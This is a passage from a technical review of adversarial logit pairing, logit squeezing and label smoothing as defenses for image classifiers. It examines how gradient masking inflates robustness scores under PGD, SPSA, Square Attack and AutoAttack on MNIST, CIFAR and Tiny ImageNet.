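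The fine-tuned model had 72.0% clean accuracy, much higher than any of the retrained networks. It also had the highest adversarial accuracy under the default ten-step attack, 31.8%, compared with 25.5% for the best adversarially trained network without pairing. Stronger attacks reversed this ranking. The fine-tuned model fell to 10.0% with 400 steps and to 3.6% with 100 restarts, while the adversarially trained network kept 16.3%.

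The network retrained from scratch with the same loss scored 17.2% under the default attack and 0.8% under the strongest. Most of the released model's advantage in the short test therefore seems to come from its earlier training on ImageNet, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks in training

In their appendix, Mosbach and colleagues test the other objection from Engstrom's group, that ALP should train on untargeted attacks. They retrained several Tiny ImageNet networks this way and compared them with those trained on attacks towards the least likely class. In this table, the final attack is again the strongest one, aimed at a random class:

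| Training | Targeted: clean | Targeted: attacked | Untargeted: clean | Untargeted: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half attacked | 46.3% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| Half attacked, with pairing | 45.2% | 13.5% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| All attacked | 41.2% | 16.3% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

The objection was right for the half-and-half mixture. Training on untargeted attacks almost doubled accuracy under attack, a gain of 8.5 points, and raised clean accuracy by eight points. Pairing with targeted attacks improved accuracy under attack by only about half as much. The M-PGD baseline that Kannan's group used on ImageNet was also trained on targeted attacks, so it may have been weakened in the same way.

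When the network was trained only on attacked images, untargeted training reduced clean accuracy to 19.6% and gave lower accuracy under attack than targeted training. The advantage of untargeted training therefore depends on the rest of the set-up. The network may have been unable to learn 200 classes from images this heavily perturbed.

Combining untargeted attacks with pairing gave the highest accuracy under attack, 20.1%. But pairing contributed only 2.2 points of that and lowered clean accuracy by 17.3 points.

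The effect of pairing also depends on which class the attack targets. When the final attack aimed at the least likely class instead of a random one, pairing raised accuracy from 15.5% to 22.2% for the untargeted half-and-half mixture, but lowered it from 21.8% to 19.7% for the network trained only on targeted attacked images. There are no results on Tiny ImageNet for attacks that accept any wrong class. Xie's ImageNet networks had done much worse under such an attack, so all of the Tiny ImageNet accuracies here could greatly overestimate robustness in the ordinary sense.

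### Later tests under AutoAttack

Later papers that propose new forms of adversarial training use ALP as a baseline. Several of them evaluate with AutoAttack, which counts any wrong class as a success and includes an attack that needs no gradients. A gain that remains under AutoAttack is therefore less likely to come from gradient masking alone.

Three of these papers compare ALP directly with adversarial training. *CAT* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) trains two networks side by side so that each learns from the other's outputs. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averages a network's parameters over successive rounds of training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on seven datasets. All three used 10-step PGD in training and a perturbation limit of 8/255 for colour images.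 Their results for the ResNet-18 architecture are below. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Paper | Adversarial training | ALP | Change (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Liu, Kuang and colleagues | 47.55% | 48.48% | +0.93 | +1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Liu, Yang and colleagues | 46.33% | 46.13% | −0.20 | −4.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | 46.34% | 48.41% | +2.07 | −9.85 |
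| CIFAR-100 | Liu, Kuang and colleagues | 24.88% | 23.51% | −1.37 | +3.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | Liu, Yang and colleagues | 23.85% | 23.57% | −0.28 | −1.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhang and colleagues | 22.89% | 21.51% | −1.38 | −14.41 |
| SVHN | Liu, Yang and colleagues | 43.02% | 45.67% | +2.65 | −1.31 |
| SVHN | Zhang and colleagues | 42.13% | 48.16% | +6.03 | −2.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Liu, Kuang and colleagues | 13.78% | 12.98% | −0.80 | −4.13 |
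| Tiny ImageNet | Zhang and colleagues | 16.33% | 18.78% | +2.45 | −2.75 |

A gain persists in some tests, but it is small and unreliable. Pairing helped on SVHN in both papers that tried it, but did not help this architecture on CIFAR-100 in any of the three papers. Results on Tiny ImageNet conflict on whether pairing helps or hurts.

Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering 15 combinations of dataset and architecture. Pairing raised accuracy under AutoAttack in 12 of them, with a median change of 0.7 points. It lowered clean accuracy in all 15. The worst case was a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, which lost 20 points of clean accuracy and also became slightly less robust.

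Zhang and colleagues' largest gains, about six points on each of three SVHN networks, are hard to explain. As they write the loss, the penalty compares the class probabilities of the two images rather than their logits. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is at most 2, so with the weight of 0.01 they used for SVHN, the penalty could add at most 0.02 to the loss. That seems too little to change the network so much. Perhaps their code pairs the logits, or perhaps the baseline runs on SVHN went badly.

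In some of these tests, ALP still compared better with adversarial training under weaker attacks than under stronger ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that ALP with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 led adversarial training by 2.1 points under 20 steps of PGD but trailed it by 0.2 under AutoAttack. For Zhang and colleagues, the lead on the same dataset and architecture fell from 4.6 points to 2.1. Liu, Kuang and colleagues found no such drop, as their ALP network matched the baseline under PGD and led it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

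Some of the benefit may come from less overfitting. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 25.0 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, compared with 8.4 points with pairing. The comparison between training with and without pairing therefore depends on when training stops. Liu, Yang and colleagues report each network at its best point and at the end of training. Their ResNet-18 with pairing was slightly behind the baseline at its best point, but at the end it was ahead by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, so stopping the baseline early helped it at least as much as pairing did.

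### Stronger baselines and other ways of pairing

Xie's ImageNet experiments left open whether pairing would also improve a strong adversarially trained network. Liu, Yang and colleagues offer some evidence on smaller images. They added ALP to their parameter averaging on a larger architecture, a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.4% to 52.4%, a bigger gain than ALP had brought without the averaging. On CIFAR-100, where averaging alone had raised accuracy from 24.0% to 29.5%, adding ALP lowered it to 28.9%.

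The same researchers think that ALP asks for too much by making the clean and attacked logits match in absolute size. Their alternative divides each logit vector by its length before comparing them:

$$(1-p)\,\left\lVert\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}-\frac{f(\tilde{x})}{\lVert f(\tilde{x})\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the network's confidence on the clean image. A network can then no longer lower the penalty just by shrinking its logits. For clean logits of (4, 1, 0) and attacked logits of (1, 3, 0), the squared distance between the normalized vectors is 0.93, and it is still 0.93 after dividing every logit by 10. Because the smaller logits also make the network less confident, the full penalty rises from about 0.06 to 0.54.

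With the averaging, the normalized penalty reached 53.8% on CIFAR-10 and 30.1% on CIFAR-100, 1.5 and 1.1 points more than ALP. The improvement is consistent with the argument about scale, but the normalized version also gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure, so the normalization may not account for all of it.

TRADES (2019), a more widely used relative of ALP, combines cross-entropy on clean images with the KL divergence between the predictions on clean and attacked images. With a ResNet-18, ALP scored 0.3 to 3.3 points below TRADES under AutoAttack on both CIFAR datasets in all three papers. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the same order on CIFAR-100, with 21.1% for ALP and 23.1% for TRADES. Kannan's group found that comparing logits worked better than the KL divergence on MNIST, but these results suggest that the finding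 does not carry over to harder datasets.

TRADES succeeds without a cross-entropy loss on attacked images, which also counts against the idea that ALP failed because the released models lacked one. Zhang and colleagues tested that form of ALP too, using cross-entropy on clean images plus pairing, although they confusingly label it CLP. It beat adversarial training under AutoAttack in 11 of the same 15 comparisons. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 17.1% with a ResNet-18 and 19.5% with a ResNet-34, while the corresponding network of Mosbach and colleagues had ended below 1%. Zhang and colleagues used a perturbation limit half as large, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

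None of these later papers tests ALP on the full ImageNet dataset, where the method first became known. Liu, Kuang and colleagues cite the computation that training requires. The closest test is by Zhang and colleagues, who used a 50-class subset with images at the usual ImageNet resolution. Adding pairing to adversarial training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 31.0% and clean accuracy from 63.3% to 61.5%. The version that applies cross-entropy only to clean images did worse, with 25.4% accuracy under attack.

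## Evidence of gradient masking: loss surfaces and query-based attacks

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the collapse of the CLP and LSQ networks under stronger PGD to gradient masking, citing plots of the loss and the spread of results across restarts. As a separate check, they tried an attack that does not compute gradients, but it failed to expose most of the networks' weakness.

### Plotting a loss surface

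An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so nobody can draw the loss over every image an attacker might choose. A loss surface shows a flat slice instead. The researcher picks two directions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each with one number per pixel value, and plots

$$z(a,b)=L(\theta,\,x+a\,r_1+b\,r_2,\,y)$$

The original image is at $a=b=0$, and high points are altered images on which the network does badly.

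For $r_1$, Engstrom and colleagues used the sign of the gradient at the original image, which is the direction of a one-step attack. For $r_2$, they used a random vector of +1s and −1s. Mosbach and colleagues used random signs for both directions.

A random direction can raise the loss far less than the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, with gradient $g$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. If the signs are random instead, the pixels' effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by only $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. When all $n$ entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the first change is $\sqrt{n}$ times the second, or 28 times on MNIST and 111 times on a 64×64 colour image.

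Researchers who plot the loss over a network's parameters have the same difficulty. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) points out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a random slice captures almost none of the training path. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) adds that random slices average out curvature, so a typical slice looks flat if the loss curves upward along half of the directions and equally sharply downward along the rest.

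Using the gradient's sign as one direction of a loss-surface slice helps, but that gradient is computed only at the original image, and a 1,000-step attack may end up somewhere quite different. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) instead uses the worst perturbation found by 40 steps of PGD. But if PGD missed the adversarial examples, the slice probably misses them too.

### Bumps, hollows and slow attacks

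Engstrom and colleagues found that the released ALP network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network around some test images, with an area of low loss close to the image. They also ran a targeted and an untargeted PGD attack on a single image and recorded the loss after every step. Both attacks succeeded on both networks but took more steps on the ALP network, and this was generally true of other images too.

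Bumps in the loss surface can explain the delay. Standard PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, and bumps make that sign change from step to step. A pixel that takes six steps forward and four back ends up only two steps from where it started. The low area can't explain the delay by itself, because PGD moves a pixel just as far on a shallow slope as on a steep one.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the attack does no better. Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the ALP paper. The check would have exposed the weakness of a short attack on the released ALP network. It is less useful if the loss has many local maxima, points where every small step lowers the loss, because an attack that reaches one stops improving even if the loss is much higher elsewhere.

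Mosbach and colleagues plotted the CLP network's loss around the first eight MNIST test images and found many local maxima. For LSQ on CIFAR-10, they found many local maxima around only some of the images.

### Why the shape of a surface is not proof

A network that Mosbach and colleagues trained on clean MNIST images with the ALP penalty shows that an odd loss surface doesn't always mean a weak defense. In their plots, the loss has a local maximum at the original image, so any small move within the plotted slice lowers it. This looks like a serious obstacle for a gradient attack, but the network kept 88.9% accuracy under the attack that reduced CLP to 4.1%.

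The low height of the surface may explain this. An attack has to raise the loss to at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, before the label can change. A peak of 0.05 is harmless if nothing else within the limit is much higher.

A smooth loss surface can be just as misleading. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) plots the loss of a robust CIFAR-10 network around four images on which PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts failed but another attack succeeded. The surfaces are smooth, but over much of the permitted region the slope leads PGD to points that don't fool the network. The paper calls the smoothness only "(weak)" evidence against gradient masking, which seems right.

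Some later papers rely more heavily on loss-surface plots. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a defense that passes images through random filters, and offers a smooth, nearly flat plot as evidence that the defense does not depend on gradient masking. The plot extends 3/255 along each of two random directions of unit length. If the length is literally 1, even a small CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, changes by only about 0.05 per value on the 0–255 scale, and almost any network would look flat at that distance.

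### What 10,000 restarts show

Mosbach and colleagues also ran PGD on the CLP network from 10,000 random starting points for each of the first 16 MNIST test images. They plotted the final losses for each image as a histogram and drew a line at $-\ln(0.1)$, about 2.30.

A loss above 2.30 means the correct class has a probability below 10%. The other nine classes share more than 90%, so at least one of them has more than 10%, and the network must give the wrong label. The label can also be wrong at a lower loss. If the correct class has a probability of 30% and another class has 60%, the loss is only 1.20. The threshold depends on the number of classes and would be $\ln 200$, about 5.30, on Tiny ImageNet.

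For some images, the loss passed the line only from a few good starting points. An imaginary example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the loss depends on a single pixel, which may move by $t$ between −0.3 and 0.3, the usual limit on MNIST:

$$L(t)=0.5+20t^2+0.4\cos(100t)$$

The loss rises from 0.9 at the original image to 2.36 at both edges, but it has ripples about 0.06 apart, and the original image is a local maximum. An attack that takes small steps uphill climbs the nearest ripple and stops. It reaches an edge only if it starts beyond about ±0.28, which happens in roughly one run in fifteen. If three such pixels all had to start in the right place, the chance would fall to about one in 3,400.

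On an image where one start in 1,000 succeeds, 20 restarts have a 2% chance of success, so an evaluator who stopped there would almost always count the image as robust. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 restarts.

The CLP results suggest that the attack's chance of success varied widely between images. A single run with the stronger steps left 29.1% of images correctly classified. If the chance were the same for every image, a second run would have cut this to about 8.5%, and ten runs would have left almost none. But 4.1% were still correctly classified after all 10,000 runs. Even for those images, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 per run, at the 95% confidence level.

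PGD can still work reliably on a loss surface with many local maxima if they are similar in height. Mądry and colleagues found such maxima in their own networks, spread far apart within the permitted region, with lower loss between them. It hardly mattered which one PGD reached. With CLP, the maxima differ in height, so the starting point can determine whether the attack succeeds.

### SPSA and the width of the bumps

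If gradients are misleading, an obvious test is to attack without them. Uesato and colleagues proposed SPSA for this purpose. At each step it draws random vectors $v$ of +1s and −1s and queries the model a small distance $\delta$ away in both directions. It estimates the gradient by averaging

$$\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

over all the vectors, and then takes a step and projects as PGD does. Uesato and colleagues reasoned that on a very uneven surface, changes over a finite distance might be more informative than the exact slope at a point.

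On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA once per image with a batch size of 8,192 for 200 steps, using at least 1.6 million queries each time. The attack left CLP with 44.8% accuracy and LSQ with 54.1%, around ten times the upper bound on robust accuracy that PGD with restarts had already established.

The rippled loss above suggests why. With $\delta=0.01$, the ripples contribute up to 34 to the estimated slope, while the overall rise towards the edge contributes at most 12, so SPSA would follow the ripples, as PGD does. With $\delta=0.1$, the ripples contribute only about 2, and the overall rise determines the direction over most of the range. Bumps that are narrow compared with $\delta$ can therefore have little effect on SPSA, but it still follows a slope and can get stuck on wider ones. This may be part of why Carlini and colleagues warn that its settings are hard to tune.

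SPSA revealed a sign of masking only when compared with a weak version of PGD. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by about 17 points more than default PGD for both CLP and LSQ, but by at most 3 points more for the adversarially trained networks without pairing. A large gap in SPSA's favor is one of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed. But PGD with stronger steps and one start lowered accuracy more than SPSA for both CLP and LSQ. Anyone who compared only those two attacks would have seen no sign of masking, even though both missed most of the adversarial examples.

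### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoided slopes altogether. Their attack sees the model's scores for each class and searches at random:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, moving each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full $\epsilon$.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, push the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original.
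3. Query the model and keep the change only if it reduces the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually become smaller, until the label changes or the queries run out.

They attacked the CLP and LSQ networks that Mosbach and colleagues released, using one run of up to 20,000 queries per image. On MNIST, the squares started at about 15 pixels wide, just over half the width of the image. The table shows accuracy under this attack, under SPSA, and under two other query-based attacks they tested for comparison.

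| Network | SPSA | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | 44.8% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| LSQ, MNIST | 54.1% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| LSQ, CIFAR-10 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, Square Attack did about as well as PGD with 10,000 restarts, and on LSQ it did better, reducing accuracy to 2.6% compared with PGD's 5.0%. It used roughly one eightieth as many queries as SPSA. The strongest evidence of gradient masking is that this simple search found adversarial examples for nearly every image without using gradients.

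This is probably because Square Attack makes large moves and checks the loss only where they end. A changed pixel usually jumps from one edge of its range to the other, so bumps in the loss between the edges don't affect the attack. On the rippled loss, it would start at an edge, where the loss is already 2.36.

Large moves can't be the whole explanation, though, because SignHunter also sets pixels to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, yet it hardly improved on default PGD on MNIST. SignHunter works through a fixed grid of blocks, while Square Attack can place a square anywhere. That freedom may explain the difference, but Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test this on the CLP and LSQ networks. On an undefended ImageNet network, they found that changing squares instead of the same number of scattered pixels cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

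Square Attack was not always the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, it left LSQ with 7.2% accuracy, while PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7%, so using Square Attack alone would have overstated this network's robustness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues do not report results for ALP, which leaves some doubt about the MNIST network that kept 88.9% accuracy under PGD. PGD is a gradient attack, and gradient attacks often miss adversarial examples on MNIST. On a TRADES network, for example, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack.

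Masking can also depend on how the attacker's limit is defined. Mądry's MNIST network showed little sign of masking when the limit applied to each pixel, as it had in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same network but limited the overall length of the change (the $L_2$ distance) to 2.5. The network's accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under Square Attack.

### When a query attack finds nothing

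Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and comparing results image by image. Average success rates can hide masking, because a gradient-free attack may do worse than PGD overall but still succeed on images where PGD fails. Success on many such images is strong evidence of masking, though failure may only mean that the gradient-free attack is weak.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of its models and takes this as confirmation that there was no gradient masking. CLP and LSQ are counterexamples to that inference. Its SPSA attack was also much weaker than Mosbach and colleagues', using 16 random samples per gradient estimate for most models. With that many samples, on a 28×28 image whose gradient entries are all equally large, the noise in each estimated entry is about seven times the entry's true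 size. Averaging over many steps reduces this noise, but SPSA would probably be weaker than PGD under these conditions whether or not the model masked its gradients.

Square Attack makes for a better check because it has a record of success against masked networks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, used it on TRADES, a close relative of ALP. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds:

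| Training run | 10-step PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 12.2% |

The unstable network looked better under PGD but was far less robust, and its loss surface was jagged. This masking appeared in seven of ten runs at these settings and in none when the batch size was doubled. Matching clean and attacked predictions can therefore produce masking in only some training runs, so a result from a single network is hard to generalize.

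Li and colleagues also used a numerical measure of whether an attack has converged. For a limit on each pixel, it works out as

$$\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-(x^k-x)\cdot g$$

where $x^k$ is the attacked image after $k$ steps and $g$ is the gradient there. This is how much further the loss could rise within the limit if it were linear from that point on. A large value means the attack stopped too early. A value near zero is less informative, since the gradient also vanishes at the top of a small peak like those around the CLP images.

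Even Square Attack can fail on a model that randomizes some of its processing, because it keeps or rejects each change by comparing two queries, and random variation can make that comparison unreliable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defense that adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions. AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They plotted a slice of the loss in the direction of an adversarial example and found extremely sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random choices. A version of PGD that averaged over the randomness and avoided another source of masking lowered accuracy to 11.3%.

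They also tested the original evaluation on a model with a known weakness. They replaced the defense's final layer and retrained it so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

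## Logit squeezing with noise as a substitute for adversarial training

The LSQ networks of Mosbach and colleagues kept almost no accuracy under a long enough PGD attack, but they may have been poor examples of the method. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) make the strongest case for logit penalties in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They combined heavy penalties with Gaussian noise in the training images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers were more accurate than an adversarially trained one under 20 steps of PGD, even though they were never trained on attacked images. They also explained why smaller logits might go together with robustness.

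### The logit gap and the gradient gap

Suppose the logits are linear in the pixels near an image. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_w$ that of a wrong one. A perturbation $\delta$ makes the wrong class win if

$$z_y+\delta\cdot\nabla z_y<z_w+\delta\cdot\nabla z_w$$

With a limit of $\epsilon$ on each pixel value, the attacker does best by moving every value the full distance in whichever direction favours the wrong class:

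$$\delta=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla z_y-\nabla z_w)$$

This brings the two logits closer by $\epsilon\lVert\nabla z_y-\nabla z_w\rVert_1$. The attack therefore succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds

$$\epsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_w}{\lVert\nabla z_y-\nabla z_w\rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the *logit gap*, and the denominator is the *gradient gap*, which measures how quickly an attacker can close the logit gap. The wrong class with the smallest $\epsilon_L$ is the easiest target.

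If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the logit gap is 3 and the gradient gap is 300, then $\epsilon_L$ is 0.01, and an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, about 0.031, succeeds easily. If training reduces the logit gap to 1, which makes the network less confident, and the gradient gap to 20, then $\epsilon_L$ rises to 0.05 and the attack fails.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrank both the logit gap and the gradient gap on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it shrank the gradient gap much more. Part of the fall in the logit gap came from smaller logits overall, and on MNIST the logits shrank further when the training attack was stronger. This led them to ask whether penalizing the logits directly would also shrink the gradients.

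Scaling down the logits shrinks both gaps by the same factor and leaves $\epsilon_L$ unchanged, so a penalty can help only if it changes more than the scale of the network's outputs.

The estimate is more accurate for some networks than for others. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, $\epsilon_L$ exceeded the limit on 55.0% of images, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the figures were 56.7% and 95.3%. The close match on CIFAR-10 is for a one-step attack, where a linear estimate is most likely to be right, and the same network's accuracy was about ten points lower under PGD.

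### Why the penalty needs noise

On MNIST, neither penalty did anything against a white-box attack until the group added noise. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at the usual limit of 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 where there is any:

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| Logit squeezing alone | 64.1% | 0.0% |
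| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Label smoothing alone | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

The network with squeezing alone had barely learned the task, so its 0% score is not a fair test of the penalty. Label smoothing gives clearer evidence, because the network trained with it classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified every attacked one.

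Shafahi and colleagues suggest that noise extends the penalty's effect from the training images to nearby points, where an attacker searches. In the linear estimate, smoothing alone reduced the gradient gap but also collapsed the logit gap. Adding noise sharply reduced the gradient gap. Squeezing with noise reduced the gradient gap and widened the logit gap.

In the MNIST networks, adversarial training left about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the next-to-last layer effectively inactive, and so did both penalties when combined with noise. Perhaps all three methods train the network to ignore features that an attacker could exploit.

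But gradient masking also produces small gradients at the clean image. A network whose loss is flat close to each image and steep a little further out gets a large $\epsilon_L$, but can still have adversarial examples within the limit. Shafahi's group came close to describing this problem. They report that less noise gave a larger $\epsilon_L$ and better results against one-step attacks, while more noise helped against iterative attacks and those that first jump out of "the flattened region", even though it gave a smaller $\epsilon_L$.

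### CIFAR-10 under longer attacks

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared newly trained Wide ResNets with the published results of Mądry's group. The attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255 and raised either the cross-entropy or the *margin loss*, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Noise levels are standard deviations on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | One step | 20 steps, cross-entropy | 20 steps, margin loss |
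|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, noise 20 | 92.7% | 76.4% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.5% | 72.1% | 52.3% | 49.7% |
| Smoothing, noise 30 | 90.7% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The squeezed networks also needed less computation to train. By the group's count, Mądry's 80,000 training iterations with 7-step PGD required as much computation as 640,000 iterations with a logit penalty, and the squeezed networks needed only 160,000 of the latter.

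The lead over adversarial training depends on the attack, though. On the worse of the two 20-step results for each network, squeezing leads by three or four points instead of almost seven. The smoothed network loses 13 points when the attacker switches to the margin loss, and falls behind adversarial training. The squeezed networks also lose more than 20 points when the attack increases from one step to 20, twice as much as the adversarially trained network.

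Shafahi and colleagues also ran longer attacks on the squeezed network with the higher noise level. Nine random restarts with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.9%. With the margin loss, accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. They concede that their network is less robust to such attacks than the adversarially trained one, but cite as advantages its higher clean accuracy, short training time and results against black-box and one-step attacks.

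An accuracy of 40.9% after 1,000 steps is still far better than anything the LSQ networks of Mosbach and colleagues achieved, and it fell by only 1.4 points over the last 900 steps. This is the best evidence that the combination gives some real robustness. However, the group tested more steps and more restarts separately, and LSQ's weakness on MNIST had appeared only when both were increased together.

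The group ran two further checks to try to rule out gradient masking. With no effective limit on the perturbation, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, so the gradients were not useless. The group also plotted the loss around eight images, using either two random directions or one random direction and the sign of the gradient, and neither kind of plot showed a convoluted surface. Both results provide little evidence about adversarial examples within 8/255.

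The black-box advantage is also doubtful, because the two networks faced different attacks. On 7-step PGD images crafted on another network, the squeezed network with less noise had 70.8% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. Both sets of images came from adversarially trained networks, but those used against Mądry's network came from a close copy of it, and attacks tend to transfer best between networks trained in the same way.

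### A weak baseline on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100 the squeezed network seemed to win even against long attacks:

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean | 7 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing and noise, 80,000 iterations | 69.8% | 30.7% | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| Squeezing and noise, 160,000 iterations | 70.2% | 37.1% | 30.9% | 26.0% |
| Adversarial training with 2-step PGD | 67.9% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 16.5% |

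The baseline had trained on only two steps of PGD, a weak form of adversarial training. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with Mądry's method, and it kept 25.3% accuracy under PGD and 24.0% under AutoAttack. Against a network like that, the lead of almost ten points would mostly disappear. Training time also fell only modestly here, from 34.3 hours to 28.8.

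Increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 200 lowered the better squeezed network's accuracy by 11 points and the baseline's by less than four. Shafahi and colleagues report only cross-entropy attacks for this dataset, although attacks using the margin loss had been stronger against their squeezed CIFAR-10 networks.

### Separating pairing from squeezing

Summers and Dinneen argued that ALP works partly by shrinking logits, and they tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. When they added logit squeezing to adversarial training without pairing, the best squeezing strength recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under 10-step PGD. Adding squeezing to ALP itself made the network worse at every strength they tried, as one would expect if ALP already shrinks the logits enough.

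Next they tested their version of the loss, which weights squeezing and pairing separately and uses cross-entropy to pull the clean and attacked predictions together. Under 10-step PGD, it did 1.9 points better than ALP and 5.6 points better than adversarial training. The last row of the next table shows the results of combining this loss with mild label smoothing and mixup. All the networks except the one in the first row trained on attacked images only.

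| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing alone | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

A 1,000-step PGD attack made no difference to ALP's lead of about three points, but SPSA cut it to 0.7 and cut the combined method's lead from nearly six points to 2.5. Summers and Dinneen conclude that both methods mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD does not reveal, but that some of the gain is real. A real gain is plausible for the combined method, but ALP's 0.7-point lead is too small to establish one, since they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images.

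The finding that logit squeezing accounts for half of ALP's benefit is based on tests with 10-step PGD, and SPSA later removed most of that benefit. The network with squeezing and no pairing was not tested with SPSA, so it isn't clear how much of the lost improvement came from squeezing and how much from pairing.

With label smoothing alone, the model lost most of its accuracy as the attack increased from 20 to 1,000 steps. On other datasets, accuracy fell much sooner, to 0.9% on CIFAR-100 and 4.4% on SVHN after ten steps.

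### How label smoothing misleads an attack

Later groups tested label smoothing with attacks that did not exist or were not common in 2018. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images with very strong smoothing and no noise. The training labels gave the correct class a probability of 19% and each of the other nine classes 9%. A network that fits such labels exactly has a logit gap of $\ln(19/9)$, about 0.75, on every image.

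| Attack, limit 8/255 | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps of half the size | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD with 20 specially chosen starts | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD images from an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

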